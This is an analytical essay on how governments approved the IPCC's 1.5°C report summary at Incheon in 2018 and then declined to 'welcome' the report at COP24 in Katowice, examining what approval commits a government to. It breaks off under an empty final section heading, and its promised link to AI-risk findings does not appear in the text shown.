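# Approving a scientific summary and accepting it politically: the 2018 dispute over the IPCC 1.5°C report, and what it implies for a US–China finding on AI risk

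## What governments agree to when they approve a scientific summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. When governments concluded the Paris Agreement in 2015, they requested a report on global warming of 1.5°C. In October 2018 the IPCC's member governments met in Incheon, South Korea, and approved the report's summary line by line. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

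Whether this apparent contradiction is real depends on what a government agrees to when it approves a scientific text. Approval may be a political commitment, a position that the government must answer for in public although no law obliges it to act. Or it may mean only that the government agrees the summary matches the report behind it. The United States and China would face the same ambiguity if they ever approved a joint finding on AI risks.

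### Two bodies, many of the same delegates

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member countries, though many are absent from any given meeting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which reports on UN environmental talks, counted 106 at the March 2026 session. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Volunteer scientists write the assessments in three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways to limit climate change). Under the IPCC's own Principles (IPCC, 2013), the reports should be "neutral with respect to policy".

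Governments handle climate policy under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. Its members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) to negotiate issues such as emissions reporting, climate finance and carbon markets.

Countries have treaty obligations under the UNFCCC and a seat in the IPCC, so leaving each body works differently. In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would withdraw from both, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Down To Earth's *Trump pulls US out of UN climate treaty* reports that withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect one year after formal notice. The IPCC responded that participation in its work was voluntary and open to all UN members, "with or without a formal announcement". Under the Principles, the IPCC must support the UNFCCC process but has no say over what a COP does with a report. The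 Katowice conference therefore had to decide separately how to receive a text that governments had already approved.

Some governments have used the same people at the IPCC and in the UNFCCC negotiations. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, gives the example of Mohammad Al Sabban, who generally led Saudi Arabia's delegation at early IPCC approvals and was also its chief UNFCCC negotiator from 1990 to 2012. David Warrilow headed the British delegation to the IPCC and negotiated scientific issues for the European Union under the UNFCCC. If a government that staffs the two bodies this way approves a summary and later refuses to accept it, it is hard to explain the conflict as one ministry not knowing what another had done.

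### Acceptance, adoption and approval

Appendix A to the IPCC's Principles, the rulebook for preparing reports, gives fixed meanings to three words that are near synonyms in ordinary English (IPCC 2013).

| Term | Text it applies to | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The Summary for Policymakers, the short summary at the front of a report | Discuss and agree on every line |
| Adoption | The longer part of a Synthesis Report, which draws together the other reports of a cycle, and the overview chapters of methodology reports | Discuss and agree section by section |
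| Acceptance | The full report | Agree, without line-by-line discussion, that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view |

Journalists often use the IPCC's terms interchangeably. *No consensus on key messages from IPCC to UNFCCC* (Raman, 2014), for example, described a Summary for Policymakers as "adopted" when governments had "approved" it in the IPCC's sense. This is harmless in a news story, but the exact sense matters in a dispute about what governments agreed to.

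Under Appendix A, approval of a summary means that it is "consistent with the factual material" in the full report. This concerns how the two documents relate, so a government could approve a summary in good faith while doubting the literature behind it. Acceptance goes further because it concerns the quality of the report itself. But Appendix A treats that judgment as the view of the working group or the Panel as a body, and makes the lead authors responsible for the content of the chapters. The cover of an accepted report must say that its contents were "not approved in detail" by governments.

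Approval and acceptance also happen at different levels. A working group, in which every member government may take part, approves the summary. The full Panel cannot then change the summary; it can only note substantial disagreements and accept the result. After acceptance, the authors may still change the chapters where needed to match the approved summary, and must list those changes in writing. Wording that governments settled in the summary can therefore end up in the science chapters.

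"Endorsement" is a looser term. Appendix A uses it for all three procedures, and in a fact sheet revised in January 2024 the IPCC says that endorsement by governments "acknowledges that the report is a definitive assessment", which is a stronger description than the definitions alone would support. A stricter sense is more useful for judging the events of 2018. In this sense, a government endorses a finding when it states, as its own position, that the finding is true. The IPCC does not ask governments to do this in any of its procedures.

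### From final draft to consensus

The co-chairs of a working group are responsible for drafting its summary, usually with two authors from each chapter. Experts and governments comment on an early version while they review the second draft of the full report. Governments then send written comments on the final draft, so the authors know in advance which phrases will be disputed. The IPCC (2011) added this last round of comments to its rules at a session in Kampala, Uganda, mostly to formalize existing practice.

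The authors have roughly two weeks to revise. Governments often receive the revised text a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Hughes, who interviewed chairs, authors and delegates and observed sessions, found that the chairs time this release carefully. An early release gives delegations time to study the text and arrive with firm positions, but a late one leads to complaints and bad feeling that carries over into the meeting.

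A session normally lasts about five days. The text appears on a screen at the front of the hall, with the passage under discussion in yellow. Its authors sit on the podium, explain what they changed and point to the chapters that support it. Delegates then ask for clarification or propose other wording, and the chair presses them for concrete suggestions. The authors judge whether each proposal fits the underlying chapter and its literature. This check is the main difference between an approval session and a treaty negotiation, where delegates may write whatever they can agree on. Delegates can still make a sentence vaguer or remove it. Progress is slow at first because every delegation can have an opinion on an introduction, and the first three or four sentences can take more than half a day.

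If delegates cannot agree on a passage, the chair moves it from the plenary to a huddle or a contact group. A huddle is a quick, informal gathering at the side of the hall or in a corridor, led by a member of the IPCC's elected Bureau. A contact group is a scheduled meeting, generally with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. In both, delegates question the authors and draft with them. In the most contested cases, delegates send a photo of the proposed wording to their capital or phone a minister. The exact wording has then had attention at a political level, so the government can hardly claim later that its scientists agreed to it on their own.

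The new wording then goes back to the plenary, where any delegation can reopen it. Several groups may meet at once, which gives large delegations an advantage. Hughes had participant lists for five approvals of a synthesis report. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of them, 104 sent an average of one delegate. As time runs out, deleting a passage is often the only way left to reach agreement on it.

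Under Principle 10 of the IPCC's Principles, governments must use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they fail, they explain their differing views and can ask to have them recorded. A scientific disagreement goes in the document itself, for example in a footnote, and a disagreement about policy or procedure goes in the report of the session.

Governments rarely want a footnote to record their objection. At the approval session in Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegate, Al Sabban, objected to wording that a smaller group had worked out with the authors while his delegation was absent. When the lead author Ben Santer lost his temper, Al Sabban told him that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection only when it would have been the only country named in a footnote. The published summary therefore doesn't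 record the objection, but nothing suggests that Saudi Arabia had changed its mind about the science.

In practice governments treat consensus as close to a requirement, and the rules barely cover what happens if it fails. The IPCC (2026) collected comments from its Bureau for a review of the Principles, and one member, Şiir Kılkış, called the lack of a plan for an approval session without consensus a "void". Another, Malak Nory, who had headed Saudi Arabia's delegation at an approval in 2021, objected that the rules set no minimum attendance, so a small number of mostly developed countries could approve key passages. She and the Saudi government also described consensus as "a red line". In March 2026 the Panel left the review to later sessions (EnviroNews Nigeria, *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*, 2026), so the 2013 report procedures, which applied at Incheon, remain in place.

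The search for consensus has also delayed agreement on the IPCC's publication schedule. By October 2026, governments had failed six times in a row to agree on when to publish the next set of reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that month's session in Addis Ababa. In December they agreed the 2027 budget but put off the decision on dates again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

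### What happens to the text

Scientists who have attended approval sessions sometimes complain that governments rewrite the science. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) tested how far this is true by comparing the drafts sent to governments for comment with the final versions. It covered the eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, completed in 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 percent. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518, excluding figures and tables.

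Researchers traced every change to the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation and classified the purpose of each. Of the 886 revisions they found, the summary's writers had made 598 before the approval session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came from the session itself. The earlier changes mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigor and explanation. In the session, policy relevance made up 15 percent of the purposes, compared with 6 percent beforehand, and delegates also asked more often for further examples and for shifts of emphasis or balance.

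Politically sensitive passages usually got longer. A passage on the apparent slowdown in surface warming, which the press had already covered, grew from 54 words to 128. But where governments could not agree, they deleted whole blocks of text. In the 2014 summary on mitigation, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments cut a 156-word box on information relevant to the UNFCCC's objective from that year's synthesis report. They had kept a box on the same subject at the impacts session months earlier, and it had grown by a third, so the topic alone does not explain the deletion. Mach and colleagues also point to how the session was managed and the mood in the room.

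These figures are evidence against the idea that governments routinely strip the summaries of substance. They are weaker evidence on whether the findings lose force, since added caveats also make a sentence longer. The detailed tracing covers only the summary the researchers knew best, and they assigned the purposes themselves. They conclude more broadly that approval builds "joint ownership" of the science between governments and scientists. That is plausible, but word counts cannot establish it. The evidence for it would be what governments do with the findings after the session.

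### What governments want from the session

Hughes attributes the struggle over wording to the approved summary's later use in UNFCCC negotiations, where it can support or undercut a national position. Governments therefore try to settle in advance what others will be able to use it to argue. In the clearest case, in 2014, some developed countries wanted to sort countries by income, which would have drawn attention to the rising emissions of large developing economies. Several of those economies wanted to keep the older division between developed and developing countries, which put the main duty to cut emissions on developed countries. A contact group met over three days but failed to resolve the dispute, and the session then deleted all the disputed figures and paragraphs. The countries opposed to the income groups had worried that "policymakers would draw on the SPM [Summary for Policymakers]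 for the UNFCCC negotiations". Some of the report's authors later published the deleted figures in *Science*, but this did not restore them to the approved text.

Other interventions followed the same logic on a smaller scale. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed to weaken or qualify the statement that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, the basis of a global "carbon budget". *Changing climate change*, a study of how that concept entered the IPCC's reports, describes how the chapter authors heard of the resistance beforehand and prepared their text to withstand it. The carbon budget was among the session's most controversial topics and, according to reports from the meeting, the last one governments approved. By the 2022 session on mitigation, Saudi Arabia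 had shifted its attention to the phasing out of fossil fuels. Hughes found seven recorded attempts to add the word "unabated" to sentences on cutting emissions, which would limit those sentences to emissions that are not captured or otherwise reduced.

Hughes also estimates that a core of about 30 governments, out of the hundred or so that attend a typical approval session, does most of this work. In the working group sessions of 2021 and 2022, the European Union and its members accounted for 24 percent of recorded interventions, India for 15 percent, Saudi Arabia for 11 percent, the United States for 9 percent and China for 3 percent. She cautions that frequency is a rough guide to influence, and a quiet delegation may let another make its argument.

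Governments would have little reason to fight over single adverbs if approval had no consequences for them, so these disputes are some evidence that they expect others to use the text. Approval may not mean that a government is content with the summary, however. Readers can't tell from the published text whether a delegation let it pass because it had won the changes it wanted or because it had lost and didn't want to be blamed for wrecking the session.

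### Four questions about political commitment

Approval does not legally oblige governments to act, so its political weight has to show in what they and others do afterwards. Four questions help distinguish the ways it could show.

1. Can the government later deny the finding without a visible reversal? IPCC practice leaves more room for this than the phrase "line-by-line approval" suggests. Consensus produces no roll call and no signatures, and the summary bears the name of a working group, with no list of consenting governments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin names countries when it reports on the plenary, but leaves the names out when it reports on huddles and contact groups. An outsider can usually show that a government attended and that the summary contains no dissent from it. Showing that it agreed is harder.

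2. Can others cite the approval against it? They need no permission to do so, and IPCC material does travel. Hughes recounts how a figure from the 2007 mitigation report, which proposed a way to share emission cuts between developed and developing countries, turned up in the negotiations at the COP in Bali that year. Governments rejected the proposal, but it shaped their discussion. What matters here is whether the words "you approved this" add any pressure beyond that of the science itself.

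3. Does approval start a follow-up process? Appendix A contains none. Once the Panel has accepted a report, no government has to respond to it or explain what it will do. Any follow-up has to come from another body. The UNFCCC's first global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, drew on the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report in this way. The refusal to welcome the 1.5°C report came at just this point, where a finding passes from the body that assessed it to the body that could act on it.

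4. Does policy change? This is the hardest to answer, because governments change course for many reasons and a new policy that follows an approval may owe nothing to it. The delegates in the room are also seldom the people who pass laws. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) notes that line-by-line approval is meant to help secure the support of governments, yet that little is known about how well parliamentarians understand the IPCC's main messages. Britain has long been among the most active participants in approval sessions, and its own legislators, as the title of that study states, still underestimate how urgently emissions need to peak.

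## The approval of the 1.5°C report at Incheon, October 2018

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had pressed for the lower limit since 2008, but researchers still knew little about how countries could meet it or how much damage it would prevent. In the decision adopting the Agreement (1/CP.21, paragraph 21), governments therefore invited the IPCC to report on both questions in 2018. The IPCC accepted in Nairobi in April 2016, and its member governments agreed on an outline in Bangkok six months later.

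Governments had invited the report through the UNFCCC and agreed on its outline through the IPCC, so they had little basis for objecting to its subject later. Saudi Arabia would argue, however, that the authors had strayed from the outline.

Ninety-one authors and 133 contributing authors worked on the report, which cites more than 6,000 references. The drafts drew about 42,000 comments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC-48)* (2018), the most detailed public account of the approval session. It was the first report the three working groups had written together, and they finished it 18 months after the lead authors first met.

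According to the report, human activities had already caused about 1.0°C of warming, and at the current rate the world would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. Even at 1.5°C, the world would lose 70 to 90 percent of its warm-water coral reefs. At 2°C the damage would be clearly worse, with up to 10 million more people exposed to the risks of rising seas. In modeled pathways that stay within 1.5°C with little or no "overshoot" (temporarily exceeding the limit), global carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. For 2°C, the summary gave a cut of about 20 percent by 2030 and net zero around 2075.

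The 45 percent figure describes how emissions change in model scenarios that meet the limit, so a government can accept the figure and still think 1.5°C is unattainable or too expensive. Governments could less easily separate the finding on current pledges from their own policies, because it compares the limit with what they had already promised to do. Delegates argued over this finding into the last hours of the session.

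### Six days of negotiation

The session opened on Monday, October 1, in Incheon's Songdo district, with more than 500 participants from over 130 countries. Governments had sent more than 3,600 comments on the June 4 draft of the summary, and the revised draft came out only on the evening before the session. Saudi Arabia objected at the start, supported by Tanzania, Egypt, Pakistan, India, Mali and Bolivia. Several delegations had prepared their positions and mandates on the June text, according to Bose (2018), *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks from the side of developing countries. Delegates with instructions for the old text might not know what their governments would accept in the new one. The delegates agreed to work from an on-screen version that showed every change since June.

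Saudi Arabia then asked for a general statement on the state of knowledge about 1.5°C and the gaps in it. The United States, China and Belgium supported the request, so it was more than an oil exporter's delaying tactic. The European Union replied that such a statement would be unusual in an introduction, and that the IPCC cannot assess literature that does not exist. Saint Lucia pointed to the 6,000 studies the authors had surveyed. As a compromise, Jim Skea, a co-chair of the working group on mitigation, proposed a sentence noting that each section identifies its own gaps. The approved summary notes gaps on the economy-wide costs and benefits of mitigation and on the cost of adaptation. The United States later cited the limits of the literature in explaining why it did not endorse the report.

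Some objections made the text more accurate. The draft estimated that about 13 percent of the world's land would change from one type of ecosystem to another at 2°C, and roughly half as much at 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia, supported by Pakistan and India, pointed out that the underlying analysis had compared 2°C with 1°C. The authors had interpolated the figure for 1.5°C. Belgium, supported by the United Kingdom, Germany and others, opposed a footnote on this and warned that the request bordered on interfering with the scientists' work. But the approved paragraph gives the figures for 1°C (4 percent) and 2°C, with ranges for both, before the estimate for 1.5°C.

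Other disputes were about responsibility. India wanted the summary to state the total carbon budget for 1.5°C and how much of it past emissions had used, because the remaining budget alone doesn't show who used the rest. Bose and Raman (2018) reported in *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* that the IPCC authors resisted because their chapters contained no such total. According to the approved text, past emissions have reduced the budget by about 2,200 billion tonnes of CO2, but a few lines later the same paragraph states that the report assessed neither the total budget nor the fraction already used. The two statements, which fit together awkwardly, were a compromise between people who still disagreed.

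The United States and China clashed over two paragraphs on international cooperation. China led a group of developing countries that wanted to ground cooperation in equity and to stress how much it mattered for poorer countries. The American delegates replied that the summary could include only what was in the underlying report. Egypt then showed them the words "principle of equity and fairness" there. According to Bose and Raman, the United States still refused, because other countries might claim in the UNFCCC talks that the principle had scientific endorsement. After more than seven hours the delegates settled on "taking into account equity as well as effectiveness", which was close to the American proposal. China's side got a sentence that calls international cooperation "a critical enabler" for developing countries.

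This account comes from an organization with sympathies in the dispute, and the Bulletin's version of the same paragraphs does not mention an American objection. If the account is right, the American delegates checked the summary against the chapters but also kept out some of the chapters' own wording because of how others might later use it.

China also objected, on the last morning, to a statement that limiting warming to 1.5°C would make sustainable development "easier to achieve", since cutting emissions that fast could itself involve large trade-offs. An author answered that the literature supported the wording and gave ecosystems and poverty as examples. After further consultations, governments approved a narrower headline statement that limiting warming to 1.5°C would avoid more harm to development than 2°C would, provided that countries make the most of synergies and keep trade-offs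 small. When China pointed out that only a few studies supported the claim that some pathways to 1.5°C avoid a technology that burns plant matter for energy and stores the CO2, the authors lowered their confidence in the claim from high to medium.

The IPCC's report of the session lists 14 people in the Chinese delegation. Most came from the weather service, research institutes and climate agencies, but one worked in the foreign ministry's Department of Treaty and Law, evidently because the government wanted a lawyer to look at the summary's wording.

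### Whether current pledges are enough

Subsection D1 of the summary concerns nationally determined contributions (NDCs), the climate pledges that countries set for themselves under the Paris Agreement. Delegates first took it up on Friday, October 5, the scheduled last day. The table compares the draft of September 30 with the approved text, using the wording that Bose and Raman published.

| Part of the paragraph | Draft, September 30 | Approved, October 6 |
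|---|---|---|
| What governments have promised | "The current NDCs submitted under the Paris Agreement" | "current nationally stated mitigation ambitions as submitted under the Paris Agreement" |
| Greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 | 52–58 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Unchanged |
| Whether this is enough | "This trajectory would not limit global warming to 1.5°C" | "Pathways reflecting these ambitions would not limit global warming to 1.5°C" |
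| Whether very challenging cuts after 2030 could make up for it | No | Unchanged |
| How to avoid overshoot and heavy reliance on removing CO2 from the air | Global CO2 emissions must start to fall "well before 2030" | Unchanged |

Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, wanted the reference to NDCs removed. It argued that assessing the pledges was outside the mandate from the UNFCCC and that governments had decided to leave NDCs out when they agreed on the outline in 2016. It also called the reference policy-prescriptive, which IPCC reports must not be. The two countries added that the pledges were only potential commitments and that some depended on financial support from others.

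The European Union, supported by many countries, argued instead that the outline required the authors to assess how fast countries were developing options for mitigation and adaptation compared with what 1.5°C would need, and that policymakers expected to learn how far the pledges fell short. In response to the charge that the text was prescriptive, the Netherlands said it was relevant to policy but did not prescribe it. Trinidad and Tobago and other small island states called the assessment critically important.

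Both sides may have had a point about the outline, since governments can leave a term out of an outline and still ask for a comparison that requires it. The Netherlands had the better argument about whether the paragraph was prescriptive. The paragraph adds up what governments have promised and compares the total with a temperature limit, without telling any country to promise more. But it makes the promises look inadequate, and countries were due to submit new or updated ones by 2020.

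In a contact group, the authors offered to describe the pledges without using the term "nationally determined contributions" (NDCs). Two countries rejected this as well, arguing that "ambitions submitted under the Paris Agreement" could only mean NDCs. They also complained that NDCs cover adaptation, while the paragraph dealt only with emissions. On Saturday the chairs presented a text that dropped the reference to NDCs but kept the one to the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Ecuador wanted the Agreement removed too, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, the Marshall Islands, Belgium, Grenada and France wanted NDCs restored.

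Consensus looked unlikely, so Skea turned to the IPCC's rule on recording differing views. The Bulletin describes exhausted delegates "reaching for never-opened rulebooks". Skea judged that the contact group's text had most support and proposed that governments approve it. Saudi Arabia and Egypt asked for their opposition to be recorded in the report of the session. Governments approved the text on that basis, and did the same with the next paragraph, D1.1.

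The new wording changed very little of the finding. It kept the emissions figure, the shortfall and the date, and anyone who follows climate policy knows what "nationally stated mitigation ambitions" are. The edit also introduced a small grammatical error. In the approved sentence, "Estimates of the global emissions outcome of" these ambitions, rather than the ambitions themselves, "would lead to" emissions of 52 to 58 billion tonnes.

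### A footnote or an entry in the record

Agence France-Presse published a different account of the ending on the same day. *S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report* (Hood, 2018) quoted an unnamed participant who said that Saudi Arabia gave way "when their objection was about to be formally recorded in a footnote", and who called it "a game of chicken" that the Saudis lost. In this account, Saudi Arabia dropped its objection to keep it from being noted, whereas the Bulletin reported that the promise to note the objection was why governments approved the text.

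Both accounts can be largely right, because only scientific disputes belong in a footnote, while procedural ones go into the session report. Saudi Arabia's complaint at Incheon was about the mandate, a matter of procedure, so it belonged there. A footnote would also have put the country's name in the summary, which ministers and journalists read. Jonathan Lynn, then the IPCC's head of communications, told AFP that governments are rarely willing to have their name at the bottom of a page with an asterisk. Saudi Arabia had already backed away from a footnote in Madrid in 1995.

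Saudi Arabia most likely stopped blocking the passage, avoided a footnote and kept its objection in the minutes. The approved paragraph, as Bose and Raman print it, has no footnote naming a country. Hood goes too far in implying that Saudi Arabia dropped its objection before it could be recorded. His sources were describing a closed meeting within hours of its end. The Bulletin is the better source for what happened in the plenary, but it doesn't explain why Saudi Arabia settled when it did. The threat of a footnote is a plausible reason.

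The session report contains the Saudi statement in full. The statement begins "As a condition for our acceptance", and in it Saudi Arabia expresses "substantial disagreement" with the references to NDCs in the summary and the underlying report. Saudi Arabia attached a list of 32 places in the underlying report that mention NDCs, including the glossary and a box on low-carbon pathways in the Gulf states. It did not dispute the emissions figure or the conclusion that current pledges are too weak. Saudi Arabia had questioned the science on other points during the week, but here it objected only to the IPCC addressing NDCs at all.

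Egypt's statement is milder than the Bulletin's word "opposition" suggests, and is closer to an interpretation of the paragraph than a dissent from it. It records Egypt's understanding that pathways based on NDCs are "potential pathways", subject to the conditions that countries, particularly developing countries, attached to their pledges.

The IPCC used the same rule more openly the following year. At its session in Kyoto in May 2019, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and four other countries objected to new guidance on estimating leaks of greenhouse gases from oil and gas exploration, because the guidance for coal was much less detailed. As IPCC (2019) records, the Panel put the six countries' views in the session report, added two footnotes on the technical points to the guidance, and wrote the text of the rule into its decision. It did so after lengthy discussions of how to reflect the lack of consensus,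 according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *49th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC-49)* (2019).

The decision on the 1.5°C report doesn't mention any disagreement. In it, the IPCC accepts the line-by-line approval of the summary and the acceptance of the underlying report, citing the ordinary procedure. The IPCC's document list for the session dates the approved summary October 6, 2018, and the session report May 21, 2019. Someone who read only the summary would not have learned that two governments had asked for their views on D1 to be recorded.

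### The American statement of October 6

The United States also had a statement added to the session report, and it covered far more than one paragraph. In it, the United States thanked the authors for their work under "considerable time pressure" and set out what American participation did and did not mean.

The United States argued that governments had not negotiated the chapters of the full report, which remain the responsibility of their authors, so acceptance of the report "does not imply endorsement by the United States" of its findings or contents. It added that approval of the summary signifies only that the summary is consistent with the full report. Since governments had not agreed to the contents of that report, it argued, approving the summary did not mean endorsing "all of the findings and key messages" in the summary either.

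The statement also criticized the evidence. It said that the literature on impacts at 1.5°C was limited and much of it recent, and that models had inherent limitations in estimating effects at specific temperatures. It added that substantial revisions to parts of the report after the second draft, some using newly available studies, had not gone through full expert and government review. Finally, because the summary mentioned the Paris Agreement, the United States repeated that it intended to withdraw from the agreement.

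The argument about acceptance is sound. It follows the IPCC's rules almost word for word, and any government could have made it about any report. The claim about the summary also has support in the rules. A government can approve a summary as faithful to the underlying report without taking a view on whether the report is true, and the United States was entitled to say that it had done so.

Its reason for saying so is weaker. Nobody had negotiated the chapters, but governments had spent six days on the summary, and the American delegation had been among the most active, so it is hard to present the summary as other people's text. Besides the wording on equity, the delegation had questioned a confidence level on fisheries because the claim rested on a single study, and the delegates changed "models" to "one global fishery model". When several European countries wanted the paragraph on energy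 to describe the decline of coal, the United States first opposed singling out one fuel and then asked for similar descriptions of other energy sources. The approved paragraph covers coal, natural gas, nuclear power, renewables and fossil fuels with carbon capture.

Governments had some influence on the chapters too. One of the documents before the Panel on October 6 listed changes to the underlying report to make it consistent with the summary. These changes may have been small, but they weaken the American argument, which depends on governments having negotiated the summary and left the chapters untouched.

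The complaint about late revisions is only partly convincing. Outside experts had no full review of material that the authors added after the second draft. But governments had their own round of comments on the June version of the summary, and they could ask the authors about any sentence during the session. The report acknowledged the limited literature in several places, which the statement cites. The limited literature is a reason to treat some findings as less certain, and the report already did so through its confidence levels.

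The statement also doesn't reject any of the findings. The United States declined to endorse "all" the findings in the summary, which left open that it agreed with some or even most of them, and it didn't say which. A reader cannot tell whether Washington accepted that human activities had caused 1.0°C of warming, or that current pledges would miss 1.5°C. Bose's reporting soon dropped the qualification. His headline read "US refuses to endorse findings", and his article left out the word "all" when describing the US position on the summary.

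The US government made its position public. *Trump admin shrugs off warnings in U.N. climate report*, from E&E News, reports that the State Department released a statement the same Saturday. The Environmental Protection Agency told reporters that the authors were responsible for the contents, according to ThinkProgress' *Trump administration tries to distance itself from alarming new climate change report* (2018). President Trump had not formed a view, saying, "I want to look at who drew it." The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that both agencies had thanked the authors while denying that the delegation's sign-off was an endorsement. American diplomats repeated the argument at Katowice in December.

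Neither the session report nor the Bulletin mentions any reply from another delegation to the statement the United States read in the closing plenary. The chair said that the statements would go into the session report, and the Panel accepted the summary. The United States therefore faced no penalty at Incheon for its disclaimer. It had helped to write the summary, let it pass, and put on record a reason why nobody should quote it as the American position. China had contested equity, costs and confidence levels during the same week but filed no statement, so it would have no reservation of its own to point to if another government later cited the summary against it.

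## The refusal to welcome the report at Katowice, December 2018

The Katowice conference, COP24, met from December 2 to 15, 2018, mainly to finish the "rulebook" for the Paris Agreement, the detailed guidance on how countries report their emissions and climate finance. The 1.5°C report was a side issue, discussed in the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), the UNFCCC committee on scientific questions. It came under the agenda item "Research and systematic observation", which mostly concerns weather stations, satellites and the agencies that run them.

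Governments had to agree on a few sentences responding to the report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Katowice Climate Change Conference* (2018) reports that they disagreed strongly in informal talks during the first week over whether to "note," "acknowledge" or "welcome" it. They also disagreed over whether to express concern about two World Meteorological Organization (WMO) publications, one on the state of the global climate and the other on greenhouse gas concentrations.

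SBSTA's chair, Paul Watkinson, put forward a draft dated December 7, UNFCCC's *Research and systematic observation* (2018). Under paragraph 2, SBSTA would have "welcomed" nine statements and submissions, including the two from the WMO, and under paragraph 3 it would have "noted with concern" what those two reported. Under paragraph 11, it would only have "noted" the IPCC report, which governments had requested in Paris, while welcoming "the efforts of the IPCC experts" and their presentations and taking note of the knowledge gaps on systematic observation. It would also have welcomed a workshop in Entebbe, Uganda, and the training offered there in using a climate database.

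### What the two verbs mean

The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (decision 55/488, September 7, 2001) defines both terms as neutral, stating that they "constitute neither approval nor disapproval." The decision covers the Assembly's own resolutions and does not bind the UNFCCC, a separate treaty body. But diplomats at a COP use the same vocabulary, and both sides at Katowice argued as if "note" was the neutral choice.

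The decision doesn't define "welcome," so its meaning has to come from how governments use it. The COP had welcomed the IPCC's two previous assessments, in 2007 in decision 5/CP.13 (UNFCCC, *Fourth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*) and in Lima in 2014 in decision 12/CP.20. A UNFCCC secretariat letter in the IPCC's files shows that SBSTA had also welcomed each part of the 2014 assessment separately.

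The letter, published as IPCC's *Matters Related to UNFCCC and Other International Bodies* (2015), also quotes the Lima decision, in which the COP called the assessment the "most comprehensive and robust" to date. After that, a decision that only "noted" the 1.5°C report would have looked like a demotion. Both precedents concern full assessments, and the 1.5°C report was a shorter special report, but the COP itself had asked for it.

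"Welcome" is a fairly weak word. Delegates who welcome a workshop are saying they are glad it took place. In the Katowice draft, SBSTA first welcomed the WMO's publications and then, in a new paragraph, expressed concern about what they reported, which separates welcoming a document from responding to its contents. On this evidence, "welcome" means a favorable reception but not endorsement in the strict sense.

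### The plenary on December 8

SBSTA held its closing plenary on the afternoon of Saturday, December 8. The fullest record is *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), which quotes the speeches at length. It was published by REDD-Monitor, a campaigning blog on forest carbon trading. *COP 24 President outlines mode of work for final week*, written by Bomzan and Raman for Third World Network, gives the same sequence of events. Watkinson got through eight items in about half an hour before he reached the draft.

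The Maldives, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), objected to paragraph 11 and asked SBSTA to welcome the report. It reminded delegates that the IPCC had accepted the report in October as comprehensive, objective and balanced, and that governments "in this room" had therefore already accepted it. The Maldives asked what signal would be sent "if we cannot welcome the best available science".

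The 48 least developed countries, the African Group, the European Union, Norway, Canada, New Zealand and Argentina backed the change. So did the Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Switzerland, Mexico and South Korea, and AILAC, a group of Latin American countries. None of the accounts from REDD-Monitor, the Bulletin and Third World Network lists China as a speaker on either side.

Four countries preferred the chair's draft. The United States said it was ready to accept the text, and repeated its October statement that the IPCC's acceptance and approval did not imply American endorsement of the findings. Kuwait wanted to keep the wording and gave no reason. Russia said it welcomed the authors' work but saw no need to welcome the report.

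Saudi Arabia's delegate spoke longest, mostly about procedure. He complained of a "war" between two words and warned that it was a bad sign for the harder negotiations on the rulebook. He said the draft was a "clean text" and that anyone who disliked it should have objected in the negotiating room. He then argued that the Maldives had made a counterproposal without formally objecting to the draft, and he refused to discuss the change until someone formally objected.

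The delegate from St. Kitts and Nevis responded that, "for the avoidance of doubt," the country objected to paragraph 11. If anything about the discussion was "ludicrous," the delegate said, it was that the UNFCCC could not welcome a report it had requested. People in the room applauded.

Watkinson suspended the meeting and invited the interested countries to the platform, where they conferred for more than an hour. He returned with a compromise that deleted the sentence in which SBSTA "noted" the report. The paragraph now began by welcoming the efforts of the IPCC experts, with the footnote containing the report's title moved to the end of that phrase. When he asked whether SBSTA could adopt the text, the interpreter prematurely announced "It is so decided," then apologized.

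The European Union rejected the compromise, saying it wanted clear language welcoming the report and not just the scientists' efforts. Colombia, speaking for AILAC, called the wording too weak, and the Maldives and Ethiopia also rejected it. At the start of the conference, governments had agreed to apply the UNFCCC's draft rules of procedure without the rule on voting, so the majority could not outvote the four countries that opposed welcoming the report. Watkinson declared there was no consensus and invoked Rule 16, under which an unfinished item moves automatically to the next session, then due in June 2019. He said he was "very disappointed" and would report the matter to the president of the conference.

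### Why the supporters rejected the compromise

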